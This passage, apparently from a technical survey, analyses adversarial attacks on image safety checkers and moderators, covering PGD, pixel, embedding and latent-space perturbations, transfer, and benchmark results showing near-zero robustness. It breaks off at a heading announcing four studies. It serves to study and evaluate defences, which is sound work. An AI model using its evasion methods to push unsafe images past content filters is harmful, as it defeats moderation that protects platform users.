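Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after each step of size α. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π moves the result back into it. For an L∞ limit, Π clips each colour value to within ε of the original. For an L2 limit, Π shrinks the whole change to length ε, and the steps usually follow the gradient itself instead of its signs.

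Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To see how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, nearly at right angles to one another, but with almost the same loss. The researchers conjecture that other gradient-based methods would do little better, but accept that isolated and much worse perturbations may exist. A checker that withstands projected gradient descent has therefore passed a strong test, but this does not prove it safe.

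### Pixel space: small changes that add up

The calculations for pixel, embedding and latent space below are illustrations with round numbers, not measurements of a real checker.

Suppose a linear score has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by 0.01. If every change has the sign that lowers the score, each contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and together they lower it by 1.0. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The first perturbation is a hundred times as effective as the second, although both have the same size under every norm and would look equally faint.

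Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the main reason adversarial examples exist. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, an aligned change moves the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. They demonstrated it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where a single gradient step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The step was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

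*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that vulnerability grows more slowly with the number of inputs than the formula suggests, because weights are smaller in layers with more inputs. Developers usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. The shift in the score then grows as √d. The example's weights of 0.01 follow this rule for 10,000 inputs. For the 786,432 colour values of a 512-pixel image, the weights would be about 0.0011, and an aligned change of 0.01 per value would move the score by about 8.9 instead of 79. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but penalising large gradients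 weakened it, and a heavy enough penalty removed it.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels square. They trained separate classifiers at each resolution and looked for the smallest mean squared change per colour value that fooled 90% of the correctly classified images. This minimum fell consistently as resolution rose, and it fell about tenfold for a classifier built on CLIP and trained on photographs of seeds. That classifier resizes every picture to 224 pixels square before passing it to CLIP's encoder, so input size can't be the whole explanation for its result.

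Why resolution has this effect is an open question. Some theorists attribute it to high-dimensional geometry. They prove that if the images of each class are spread smoothly enough over the space of possible inputs, nearly all of them lie close to a decision boundary, whatever the classifier. Real images don't meet this condition. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies, it shrank at least exponentially as the number of input dimensions grew. With their estimates, one well-known theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative. The estimates come from heavily augmented images of at most 96 pixels square, but the gap is so large that better data would be unlikely to make the bound useful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues look for the cause in the classifiers instead, which fits the penalty experiments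 better.

The linear explanation also fails in several ways. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, successful perturbations aligned less and less with the gradient at the starting image, and some pointed partly against it. Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, are far from linear because they respond only to inputs close to a few learned points. The one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested still made errors in 55.4% of cases after a gradient step, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. Image files store only 256 levels per colour, so a change of less than about 0.002 of the full range disappears when the attacker saves the picture.

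### Embedding space: a small rotation

Suppose a safety checker like Stable Diffusion's has a cosine threshold of 0.25 for some concept, and an unsafe image scores 0.30. These cosines correspond to angles of 75.5° and 72.5°, so rotating the image's vector about 3° directly away from the concept gets it under the threshold. Changing the vector's length has no effect, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

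The direction of the rotation matters as much as it did for pixels. Stable Diffusion's checker uses 768-dimensional vectors, so a 3° rotation in a random direction typically changes the similarity by about 0.002, one twenty-fifth of the 0.05 required. A real checker also has more than one concept, and the vector's similarity to each must fall below that concept's threshold. Rotating the vector away from one concept can move it towards another, though in 768 dimensions many directions lower several similarities together.

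Three degrees sounds like a very small margin, but the attacker can't give the checker a vector. The checker receives an image and computes the vector itself, so the rotation is only useful if some image produces it. For small changes, the encoder E behaves approximately as

> E(x + δ) ≈ E(x) + Jδ,

where the matrix J lists how fast each of the 768 numbers changes with each colour value. If the encoder responds strongly in the required direction, a faint change to the picture produces the rotation. If it responds weakly, the necessary change may exceed any reasonable budget. The angle alone can't tell these cases apart.

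The image must also still show the unsafe content. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until its CLIP vector lay close to that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise with standard CLIP, but resembled the photograph with a version of CLIP that they had trained to resist perturbations. A standard CLIP vector therefore guarantees little about how an image looks, and it seems fairly easy to match the vector of nearly any natural photograph if the image may look like anything. An attacker on a safety checker needs to change the vector while keeping a given picture intact, and the experiment did not test how often that is possible.

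None of this applies to the generator's embeddings. Changing the conditioning vectors changes the generated image that the checker scores. If the checker no longer flags the image, the unsafe content may be gone too. Rotating a conditioning vector by 3° also doesn't rotate the checker's vector by any fixed angle.

### Latent space: fewer directions

An attacker who changes the latent z needs to know how the checker's score s depends on it, and the chain rule gives the answer:

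> ∇_z s = J_Dᵀ ∇ₓs

J_D lists how fast each colour value changes with each latent value. For each latent value, the formula adds up its effects on all the colour values, weighting each effect by how strongly the score depends on that colour value. For an attack on the starting noise, the formula has one more matrix for each denoising step, and multiplying these matrices together can magnify a small change or shrink it almost to zero.

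We can simplify the decoder to a linear one, x = Az + b, where A has orthogonal columns of unit length, one for each of the 16,384 latent values in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Every change the attacker can make through the latent then lies in a subspace with 1/48 as many dimensions as pixel space, so the attacker can use only the part of the score's pixel gradient inside that subspace. If the classifier is oriented at random relative to the decoder, this part has on average 1/48 of the gradient's squared length, and so about 1/√48, or 0.14, of its length. With the same L2 pixel budget, the best pixel change therefore moves the score about 6.9 times as much as the best latent change.

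The calculation is a special case of a theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016). If an attacker can only change a linear classifier's input within a random subspace with m of the d input dimensions, the smallest successful change becomes longer by a factor of about √(d/m). For a single random direction in a 512-pixel image, the factor is about 887. An attacker restricted to the latent subspace loses 98% of the dimensions but can still succeed with a change less than a hundredth as long as random noise would need to be. The theorem extends to curved decision boundaries that are nearly flat at the relevant scale, which for the dimensions used here means a radius of curvature at least about 240 times the image's distance from the boundary.

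The reliability of the factor of seven depends mainly on the assumption of random orientation. Classifiers and decoders both learn from natural images, so a classifier may well be most sensitive to the kinds of change that a decoder produces. If the latent subspace contained a quarter of the gradient's squared length instead of 1/48, the handicap would shrink from sevenfold to twofold. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compares attacks that search in an autoencoder's learned space with attacks that search in a linear space of 9,024 dimensions, chosen by principal component analysis. The autoencoder made the attacks much stronger, whereas the linear space hardly improved on the baseline. Classifier gradients therefore seem to have a structure that a suitable network can learn, but this result does not show whether an image generator's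 decoder captures it.

The images a real decoder can produce also form a curved surface, or manifold, in pixel space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes this as the main limitation of attacks that work purely in latent space. Its method adds the difference between two decoded images to the original image, which doubles the number of available dimensions. In the linear example, doubling would reduce the handicap from 6.9 to 4.9. Adding the difference to the original also avoids reconstruction error. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce a photograph exactly, so encoding and decoding it would alter it before the attacker made any deliberate change.

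Latent attacks often have looser budgets too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and aims to keep the decoded picture within an L∞ limit. Clipping the colour values and re-encoding the picture would disturb the latent, so the method instead penalises each value that exceeds the limit. The search can accept some violations if they raise the loss enough. In the linear example, a budget seven times as large would cancel the handicap.

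The main argument for latent space is that its perturbations tend to be smoother, and so survive resizing better. Pixel gradients tend to produce fine-grained noise, while a small change to a latent decodes into a broad, gentle variation. Suppose software shrinks a picture by averaging each block of four pixels. If two pixels in a block have gone up by 0.01 and two have gone down by 0.01, the average is unchanged and the perturbation disappears. If all four have gone up by 0.01, the average rises by 0.01 too. A pixel attacker who knows about the shrinking can include it in the gradient calculation and will find changes that survive, so smoothness most helps an attacker who doesn't know how the target prepares its images.

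With the same starting image, pixel limit and target, the best pixel attack against a known classifier is at least as good as the best latent attack. This prediction does not depend on any assumption about linearity or orientation. Every decoded image is also a set of colour values, so a pixel attacker can choose any image that a latent attacker can, and many others. If a latent attack does better in such a test, either its limit was looser or the pixel search did not find the best solution.

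Staying on the decoder's manifold also affects what kind of error the attacker finds. According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold of natural images, but others exist on it, and classifiers that resist those tend to be more accurate on new images. A failure on the manifold is thus close to an ordinary classification mistake. Moving along the manifold can also change what the picture shows, so images from a latent attack need a more careful content check than those from a faint pixel attack.

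### Why a perturbation may transfer

An attacker who can't compute a hosted checker's gradient may compute a perturbation on a public model and hope that it transfers. In the linear example, this should work when the two classifiers' weight vectors point in similar directions. If the vectors have equal length and the cosine between them is ρ, the most effective perturbation of a given L2 size against one classifier moves the other's score ρ times as far, or 30% as far when ρ = 0.3. If the weights are unrelated, ρ is typically about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, and the perturbation does no better than noise.

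Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that ρ is often large because networks trained on similar data resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they computed perturbations on a deep network for handwritten digits and applied them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When the deep network and the linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. The higher agreement with the linear classifier supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still far above chance with nine possible wrong answers, so the models must share something besides the linear part.

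Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where the attacker applies the change. They imagine two networks that give identical outputs for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector and w is a list of weights. The second uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels out in the product, so a change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. But adding δ to the internal vector shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), which generally differ.

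If Q is a random rotation, the shift in the second network is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker. Its average size, as a share of the shift in the first network, is about √(2/πH) for vectors of length H. For H = 768 this is 3%, and the chance of keeping even a fifth of the effect is below one in two million. Gupta and colleagues then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Perturbations of the input worked almost as well on classifiers that had not been used to compute them. Perturbations of internal vectors mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. The experiment allowed large perturbations, so it is better evidence of this difference between input and internal perturbations than of how well faint perturbations transfer.

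This is compatible with Shaar and colleagues' expectation that latent attacks transfer better than pixel attacks, because the two groups change different things. Gupta and colleagues edit vectors inside the classifier under attack. Shaar and colleagues edit the latent of a separate image generator, decode it, and give the resulting image to the target classifier, so their attack counts as a change to the input. They expect better transfer because fine-grained noise relies on peculiarities of one architecture, while broad variations affect features that many architectures use.

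An attacker therefore cannot reuse a rotation found in one safety checker's CLIP embedding space against a checker whose CLIP model has different coordinates. An image that produces the rotation in the first model may still evade the second checker, to the extent that both models respond to the same visual features.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To test whether the choice of space makes an attack stronger, an experiment has to vary only the space. Attacks named after different spaces may differ in other ways. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "latent space attack" and a "pixel space attack" on software that recognises AI-generated pictures. Both change colour values, but they have different objectives. The latent version aims to move the picture's latent as far as possible from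 the original one, and the pixel version aims to make the picture differ as much as possible from the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Comparing these attacks would therefore compare objectives rather than spaces. A comparison of spaces needs attacks that share an objective, such as the loss of the same checker, but optimise different variables.

The budget must apply to the picture that reaches the checker, because that is the only thing all the attacks have in common. Even then, the choice of norm can favour one kind of attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues convert an L∞ limit into a comparable L2 limit by multiplying it by √d, so 0.01 becomes about 8.9 for a 512-pixel image. An attack that changes every colour value by the full 0.01 reaches that L2 limit. A smooth latent change that peaks at 0.01 but has a typical size of a third of that reaches only about 3.0. Equal L∞ limits would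 therefore restrict the latent attack more than equal L2 limits, so a careful study reports both. It also discards any picture that breaks the limit and shows success rates over a range of limits, because which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the limit.

Both attacks should start from the same unsafe pictures, all of which the checker blocks before any change. The latent attack also needs a control in which the experimenter encodes and decodes each picture without deliberately changing it. If the checker passes some of these reconstructions, the cause is detail lost in the autoencoder rather than the attack's search. People who don't know which attack produced a picture should judge whether it still shows the unsafe content, because latent changes are more likely to remove it.

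Search effort is harder to equalise. Each latent step includes a backward pass through the decoder, so a hundred latent steps take longer than a hundred pixel steps, and an experimenter can match the number of steps or the computing time but not both. Each attack also needs its own tuning of step size and number of restarts. If the pixel attack loses to a latent attack under the same strict limit and with full knowledge of the checker, the experimenter should give it more restarts before concluding anything, because the pixel attack could have found the same image.

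For attacks on an unseen checker, the attackers' knowledge must also match. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, records the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries, and the access to the target for each attack. Knowledge should include how the target resizes and crops its images. Shaar and colleagues average their gradient over random resizing and cropping, which by itself helps a perturbation survive an unknown checker's preprocessing. A pixel attack without this averaging would be at a disadvantage unrelated to pixel space. The comparison should therefore include a pixel attack with the same averaging, and ideally a second whose perturbation is also as smooth as the latent attack's. If the latent attack still transfers better than the smooth pixel attack, the decoder contributes something beyond smoothness.

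## Tests of image classifiers on their own

The most direct way to test a safety checker against perturbations is to run it outside the pipeline. The tester starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and follows the gradient to find a faint change that reverses the label. The test needs no generator, so any error comes from the classifier. The tester has full access to the model and controls the final image. An attacker would have the same access and control if a platform screened uploads with an open-source classifier that the attacker had downloaded.

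### The UnsafeBench images and classifiers

Qu and colleagues first posted *UnsafeBench* in 2024. They took 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's April 2022 policy for DALL·E, ranging from sexual and violent images to deception and spam. They turned the definitions into 158 search terms with help from a language model. They then used these terms to search LAION-5B, which indexes billions of captioned images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, mostly from Stable Diffusion.

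The searches returned 12,932 different images. Two of the researchers independently labelled each image as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third labelled those they disagreed on. Removing the unusable images left a dataset of 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The eight classifiers all date from 2023 or earlier. Five are the conventional ones described earlier: Q16, MultiHeaded, Stable Diffusion's checker, the LAION NSFW detector and NudeNet's whole-image classifier. The other three are vision-language models: GPT-4V and the seven-billion-parameter versions of two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA uses CLIP to encode the image and a language model to write the reply. As with GPT-4V, a second language model sorted the replies into safe, unsafe or uncertain.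 Refusals counted as unsafe.

For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues drew three random samples of 500 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They perturbed the images with three gradient methods, limiting every perturbation to an L∞ norm of 0.01. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear near the current image and moves the image the shortest distance to the approximated decision boundary. As a control, they added random Gaussian noise within the same limit.

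The vision-language models needed a different objective, because raising the loss on the reply "the image is safe" may only make the model write something irrelevant. Qu and colleagues instead lowered the loss on a reply giving the opposite verdict, and stopped when a second language model classified the model's reply as giving the wrong label for the image.

### Results

The table gives the mean robust accuracy over the three samples. The standard deviation never exceeds 0.040.

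| Classifier | Images | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | Real | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
| Q16 | Generated | 0.999 | 0.313 | 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | Real | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.999 | 0.474 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.408 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Real | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
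| Stable Diffusion's checker | Generated | 0.999 | 0.353 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.355 |
| LAION NSFW detector | Real | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| LAION NSFW detector | Generated | 0.999 | 0.451 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.444 |
| NudeNet | Real | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |
| NudeNet | Generated | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.290 |
| LLaVA | Real | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |
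| LLaVA | Generated | 0.959 | 0.648 | 0.587 | 0.469 | 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP | Real | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 |
| InstructBLIP | Generated | 0.999 | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.324 | 0.634 |

NudeNet has the lowest average, about 0.29, and random noise accounts for 0.25 of that. Its average over the three attacks alone is about 0.07 on real images and 0.05 on generated ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute NudeNet's low score to its training. Its developers trained it from scratch on about 160,000 images, whereas the other conventional classifiers use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. The table only partly supports this explanation. The CLIP-based classifiers do far better under FGSM, but all five fail almost completely under PGD, and Stable Diffusion's checker does slightly worse than NudeNet under DeepFool. NudeNet is also the only conventional classifier tested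 that doesn't use CLIP, so its architecture or training images could explain the difference equally well.

The samples mix safe and unsafe images, so robust accuracy doesn't directly give the share of unsafe images that would evade the filter. For the conventional classifiers under PGD, that share must still be close to 100%, because a robust accuracy of 0.003 means that only one or two of 500 images kept their correct label. The share is much less certain for LLaVA, whose robust accuracy of 0.712 on real images means that 144 of 500 changed label. If 200 of the 500 were unsafe, anywhere from none to all of those 144 could be unsafe images, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 72%.

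Each classifier was also tested on a different set of pictures, because the samples included only pictures it had already labelled correctly. A less accurate classifier was therefore tested on an easier set.

### Are vision-language models more robust?

Qu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are vulnerable to white-box attacks but more resilient than conventional classifiers. LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the two vision-language models, both have higher averages than any conventional classifier. Their lowest results are also higher, at 0.458 for LLaVA and 0.163 for InstructBLIP, both on real images under DeepFool.

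These figures are upper limits on robustness, and the attacks appear to have fallen well short of the worst case. PGD was the strongest method against the conventional classifiers, but DeepFool succeeded more often against LLaVA and InstructBLIP, so PGD must have missed perturbations that exist within the limit. An attacker can also try all three methods on each image. The share of images that survive all three can't be higher than the lowest of the three results and is probably lower. Aiming at a single target reply may also have made the search harder, because many differently worded replies would count as the wrong verdict.

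LLaVA is also less stable than the conventional classifiers under random noise, which changed about one in twenty of its answers. Both open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, had modest accuracy before any attack, with overall F1 scores of 0.549 and 0.559 across the 11 categories, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4V. On sexual images alone they scored 0.780 and 0.777, close to the 0.785 of Stable Diffusion's checker.

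Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images to make a classifier called PerspectiveVision. Under the same attacks, its average robust accuracy was 0.952 on held-out UnsafeBench images and 0.912 on the AI-generated images that MultiHeaded's developers had used for training. With PGD alone, the figures were 0.926 and 0.886. The improvement is surprisingly large, since the researchers did not train PerspectiveVision on perturbed images. Fine-tuning may have moved typical images further from the decision boundary, or it may have made the gradient less useful to these attacks while perturbations that fool the model still exist.

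When Croce and colleagues measured high robustness in their own encoders, they used several checks to tell these explanations apart. They raised the perturbation budget to confirm that accuracy eventually fell to zero, ran the search for ten times as many steps, and added an attack that uses no gradients. Similar checks would make PerspectiveVision's scores more convincing.

GPT-4V is missing from the table because OpenAI does not release the gradients that all three methods need. In principle, a tester can estimate a gradient from queries alone by changing one colour value at a time and recording how the score changes. This would take about 150,000 queries per gradient for an image 224 pixels square. At the rate Qu and colleagues paid, about two cents and three seconds per image, one step of the attack would cost about $3,000 and take five days if the queries ran one after another. Even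 then, slightly changing one colour value would almost never change a reply of "safe" or "unsafe", so nearly every entry in the estimated gradient would be zero. Practical black-box attacks search in other ways, and their results aren't comparable with those in the table.

### Real and generated images

Average robust accuracy is lower on generated images than on real ones for every classifier except InstructBLIP. MultiHeaded drops the most, from 0.507 to 0.408. The gap is most obvious under FGSM, where Stable Diffusion's checker falls from 0.603 to 0.353. Under PGD, the conventional classifiers show no gap because they score almost zero on both kinds of image.

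Qu and colleagues found that four of the conventional classifiers tended to be less confident on generated images before the attack, which suggests that these images start closer to the decision boundary. The loss also tended to rise more on generated images when FGSM changed them by the same amount, so being closer to the boundary may not be the only cause.

They suggest that the generated images differ too much from the photographs used to train most of these classifiers. The generated images are noisier and more complex on average, and their CLIP vectors form a separate cluster. But unfamiliarity can't be the full explanation, because MultiHeaded was trained only on AI-generated images and still shows the largest drop. Unsafe images also make up 36% of the usable real images and 44% of the generated ones. If unsafe images are easier to flip than safe ones, this difference explains some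 of the gap. A cleaner test would compare real and generated images of the same scenes.

The figures for generated images are the relevant ones for a filter that checks a generator's output. They come mostly from versions of one family of generators from 2023 or earlier, so they may not apply to current models.

### Detection by nearest labelled image

An operator can build a classifier without training a decision rule. They collect pictures with known labels, compute a vector for each with an image encoder, and give a new picture the label of the stored picture with the most similar vector. They can update this classifier by adding examples, with no further training.

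Croce and colleagues tested this method in February 2025 with a collection of 500 safe pictures, 500 pornographic ones and 500 suggestive ones. The suggestive pictures formed a buffer class, which an operator could use to mark uncertain cases. The detector compared each test picture with all 1,500 by cosine similarity.

The attacker in this test knew the encoder but not the stored pictures, so the test is grey-box. To disguise an unsafe picture, the attacker gathered a few safe pictures and adjusted the colour values of the unsafe one to bring its vector closer to theirs. These changes were limited to 8/255, or about 0.031, three times the limit in UnsafeBench. The table shows the results for the unsafe pictures with five standard encoders or combinations of encoders. DINO is an image encoder that, unlike CLIP, has no text encoder. DreamSim measures visual similarity with existing encoders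 fine-tuned on human judgements, and its largest version combines three of them.

| Encoder | Labelled unsafe before the attack | Labelled unsafe after the attack | Labelled safe after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional version | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 92.6% | 4.0% | 88.4% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 77.1% |
| DreamSim, DINO only | 92.8% | 19.6% | 63.8% |
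| DreamSim, three encoders | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% |

Hiding the stored pictures therefore gave little protection. The attacker didn't need to know which one would be the nearest match, because moving the unsafe picture towards safe pictures in general was usually enough. Combining three encoders didn't help much either when the attacker had the gradients of all three. With the convolutional CLIP, the buffer class caught only 6.8% of the perturbed unsafe pictures, so most of them went straight from unsafe to safe.

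A separate experiment suggests that the weakness lies in the encoders rather than the labelling rule. Croce and colleagues used each encoder to judge which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. Four standard CLIP encoders agreed with human judgements in 82% to 87% of cases in one test set. After the attacker perturbed the reference picture with a limit of 4/255, agreement fell to 0.0% for all four. Guessing would give 50%, so the attacker could control the answer every time. CLIP encoders fine-tuned on perturbed images were far more robust in both experiments.

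### The LAION NSFW detector

Two groups independently tested the LAION NSFW detector, which consists of a CLIP encoder followed by a small network trained on about 240,000 samples. LAION has used the detector to remove 176 million images, about 3% of the total, from a revised version of LAION-5B. Anyone who could fool it might get explicit images into a dataset that developers use for training.

Croce and colleagues found that the classifier correctly identified 99.6% of unsafe images and 98.2% of safe ones when the images were unperturbed. Under a full white-box attack with a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 0% for both classes. Qu and colleagues had already measured robust accuracy of 0.001 on real images and 0.000 on generated ones under PGD, with a limit about a third as large. The two tests used different images and different implementations of the attack, so the result is unlikely to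 be due to a peculiarity of one experiment.

Croce and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detector's CLIP encoder but not the small network after it. The attacker used the same method as against the nearest-image detector, moving the unsafe image's vector towards those of safe images. Keeping the small network secret helped, but the detector still caught only 28.2% of the unsafe images.

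The nearest-image detector with convolutional CLIP kept only 4.2% in a matching two-class test. The two detectors use different CLIP encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden network. The attack also suits the nearest-image rule better, because a vector that moves towards typical safe pictures is likely to end up near a stored safe picture, whereas a trained network may have its boundary somewhere else.

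The 28.2% is the more relevant figure for a company that adds a private classifier to a public CLIP encoder. The attacker made no queries to the detector, and someone who could submit several versions of a picture and see which ones passed might do better, so the figure is not a guaranteed minimum.

### Random noise

In UnsafeBench, random noise with a limit of 0.01 changed at most about one label in a thousand for the conventional classifiers, while PGD with the same limit changed almost all labels. This is consistent with the earlier linear calculation, which predicted that a perturbation aligned with the gradient would be far more effective than random noise of the same size.

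Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, added much stronger Gaussian noise to generated images and measured NudeNet's confidence that the images contained nudity. They were using NudeNet's scores to guide a method for removing concepts from generators, so they needed to know when the scores became unreliable. The confidence was 0.77 on the clean images. It fell to 0.68 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, to 0.51 when they doubled the noise, and to 0.25 when they tripled it.

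If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the weakest of these noise levels is at least five times as large overall as any perturbation in UnsafeBench, yet it lowered the confidence by only 0.09. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe NudeNet as highly resilient to moderate distortion, which is fair for random distortion. That resilience does not extend to attacks, since NudeNet's classifier failed almost every time in UnsafeBench under a much smaller perturbation.

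The figures are confidence scores, so they don't measure the share of images detected. A threshold of 0.5 would catch every image in a set where all score 0.51, but only half of a set where half score 0.90 and half score 0.12, even though both sets have a mean confidence of 0.51.

Strong noise is still a threat, though a cruder one. It requires no gradient, copy of the classifier or expertise. At a standard deviation of 0.15 the picture is visibly grainy, which rules it out for an attacker who needs the change to be invisible, but the person in Gilmer and colleagues' social-media scenario might accept the damage.

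### From a classifier to a service

An isolated test comes closest to a real attack when a platform screens uploads with a public classifier. The attacker controls the final image, and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows, so a bypass is nearly always an end-to-end success. However, Croce and colleagues perturbed images that were already at the encoder's input size, 224 pixels square. A platform shrinks larger pictures first and may also compress them, so an attacker who doesn't know these steps will probably succeed less often than the tables show.

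A platform may also run several classifiers, for example blocking a picture if either the LAION detector or NudeNet flags it. Both had a robust accuracy of practically zero under PGD, but they were attacked separately, with different perturbations. To get past this filter, a single perturbation has to fool both classifiers. This may well be possible, since the attacker can add the two losses together, but the separate results don't show how often it works within the same perturbation limit. Platforms may also have human moderators and user reports, and a faint perturbation doesn't hide the content from people.

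The results apply much less directly to a hosted generator, because the user can't alter the image between the decoder and the checker. A robust accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't estimate how often a prompt or an uploaded picture will get unsafe content through. It does show that almost every image the checker blocks has a nearly identical version that it would pass. An isolated test leaves out the generator, so it can't show whether a user could steer the generator to one of those versions.

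A good result in an isolated test would be equally limited, because a classifier that withstood every small perturbation could still miss unperturbed unsafe images, such as explicit pictures in the style of a painting.

### Moderators released since 2024

The classifiers in these tests are old for this field. A brief search found no published white-box evasion test of an image moderator released in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest results are two on somewhat newer moderators.

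In 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision, a vision-language model trained to moderate conversations that include images. It judges the text and the image together. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarises Meta's own test, in which PGD with a limit of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%. Assuming the attack did not correct any earlier mistakes, the model still caught 38% of the harmful items it had originally caught (30% out of 79%). This figure can be compared with UnsafeBench's robust accuracies. It is well above the near-zero scores of the conventional classifiers, even though the limit was three times as large. This may be partly because the attacker changed only the image, which left any harmful text for the model to detect.

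Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, tested the opposite attack on four multimodal moderators, making them flag harmless pictures as unsafe. The attacker adds faint perturbations to the pictures and spreads them. Users download the pictures and include them in ordinary requests, which the service then refuses. The attacker has the moderator's weights but can't know what text a user will add, so the attack targets the image encoder, moving the picture's vector towards those of many unsafe images. It succeeded in 78% to 84% of cases with text the attacker had not seen.

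These rates show that small pixel changes can still control the decisions of purpose-built moderators, but they don't measure how often an attacker could evade those moderators. A moderator may flag a request because of one strong sign of unsafe content in either the image or the text, so the attacker in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* has to create only one such sign, while an attacker trying to evade the moderator has to suppress all of them. Evading the LAION detector was also harder than causing false alarms when the attacker knew only its encoder. The detector kept the correct label for 28.2% of unsafe images but only 13.1% of safe ones.

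## Tests through the whole generation pipeline

In an isolated test, the attacker perturbs the same picture that the classifier examines. But a user of a hosted generator can only perturb an upload, and the classifier examines a new picture that the generator makes from it. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 test attacks through this full pipeline, mainly on open models, where researchers can run every component themselves.

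### From the upload to the checker

When a service edits an uploaded picture x, the checker's score comes out of a chain:

> score = S( D( G( E(x + δ), c, n ) ) )

E compresses the perturbed picture into a latent. G runs the denoising steps, using the prompt's conditioning vectors c and random starting noise n. D decodes the result, and S is the checker. If the picture serves as a prompt instead, E is the generator's image encoder, and its output becomes part of c.

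A perturbation must change E's output enough to steer the denoising, or the denoising may remove it. Shi and colleagues say this is why they aimed Mirage at the encoder. The starting noise is also random, so a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next.

The perturbation budget now limits only the change to the uploaded image, so the generated picture can still change completely. A faint perturbation to a photograph of a clothed person might make the generator draw a nude person, or might spoil the unsafe picture the attacker wanted. Someone therefore has to judge the output's content separately.

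### Keeping the content while passing the checker

An end-to-end attack succeeds only when the checker fails to flag an unsafe image. The attacker has to steer the generator towards images that are unsafe but still pass, and these two requirements conflict. Making the output more explicit usually moves its CLIP vector closer to the concepts the checker screens for, while moving the vector away from those concepts may remove the explicit content.

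An attacker who knows the checker can combine the goals of producing harmful output and evading the checker in one objective, and choose how much weight to give evasion. If the weight is too low, the checker blocks the output, and if it is too high, the output is harmless. Experiments are needed to determine how hard it is to find a weight that avoids both failures.

### Four studies

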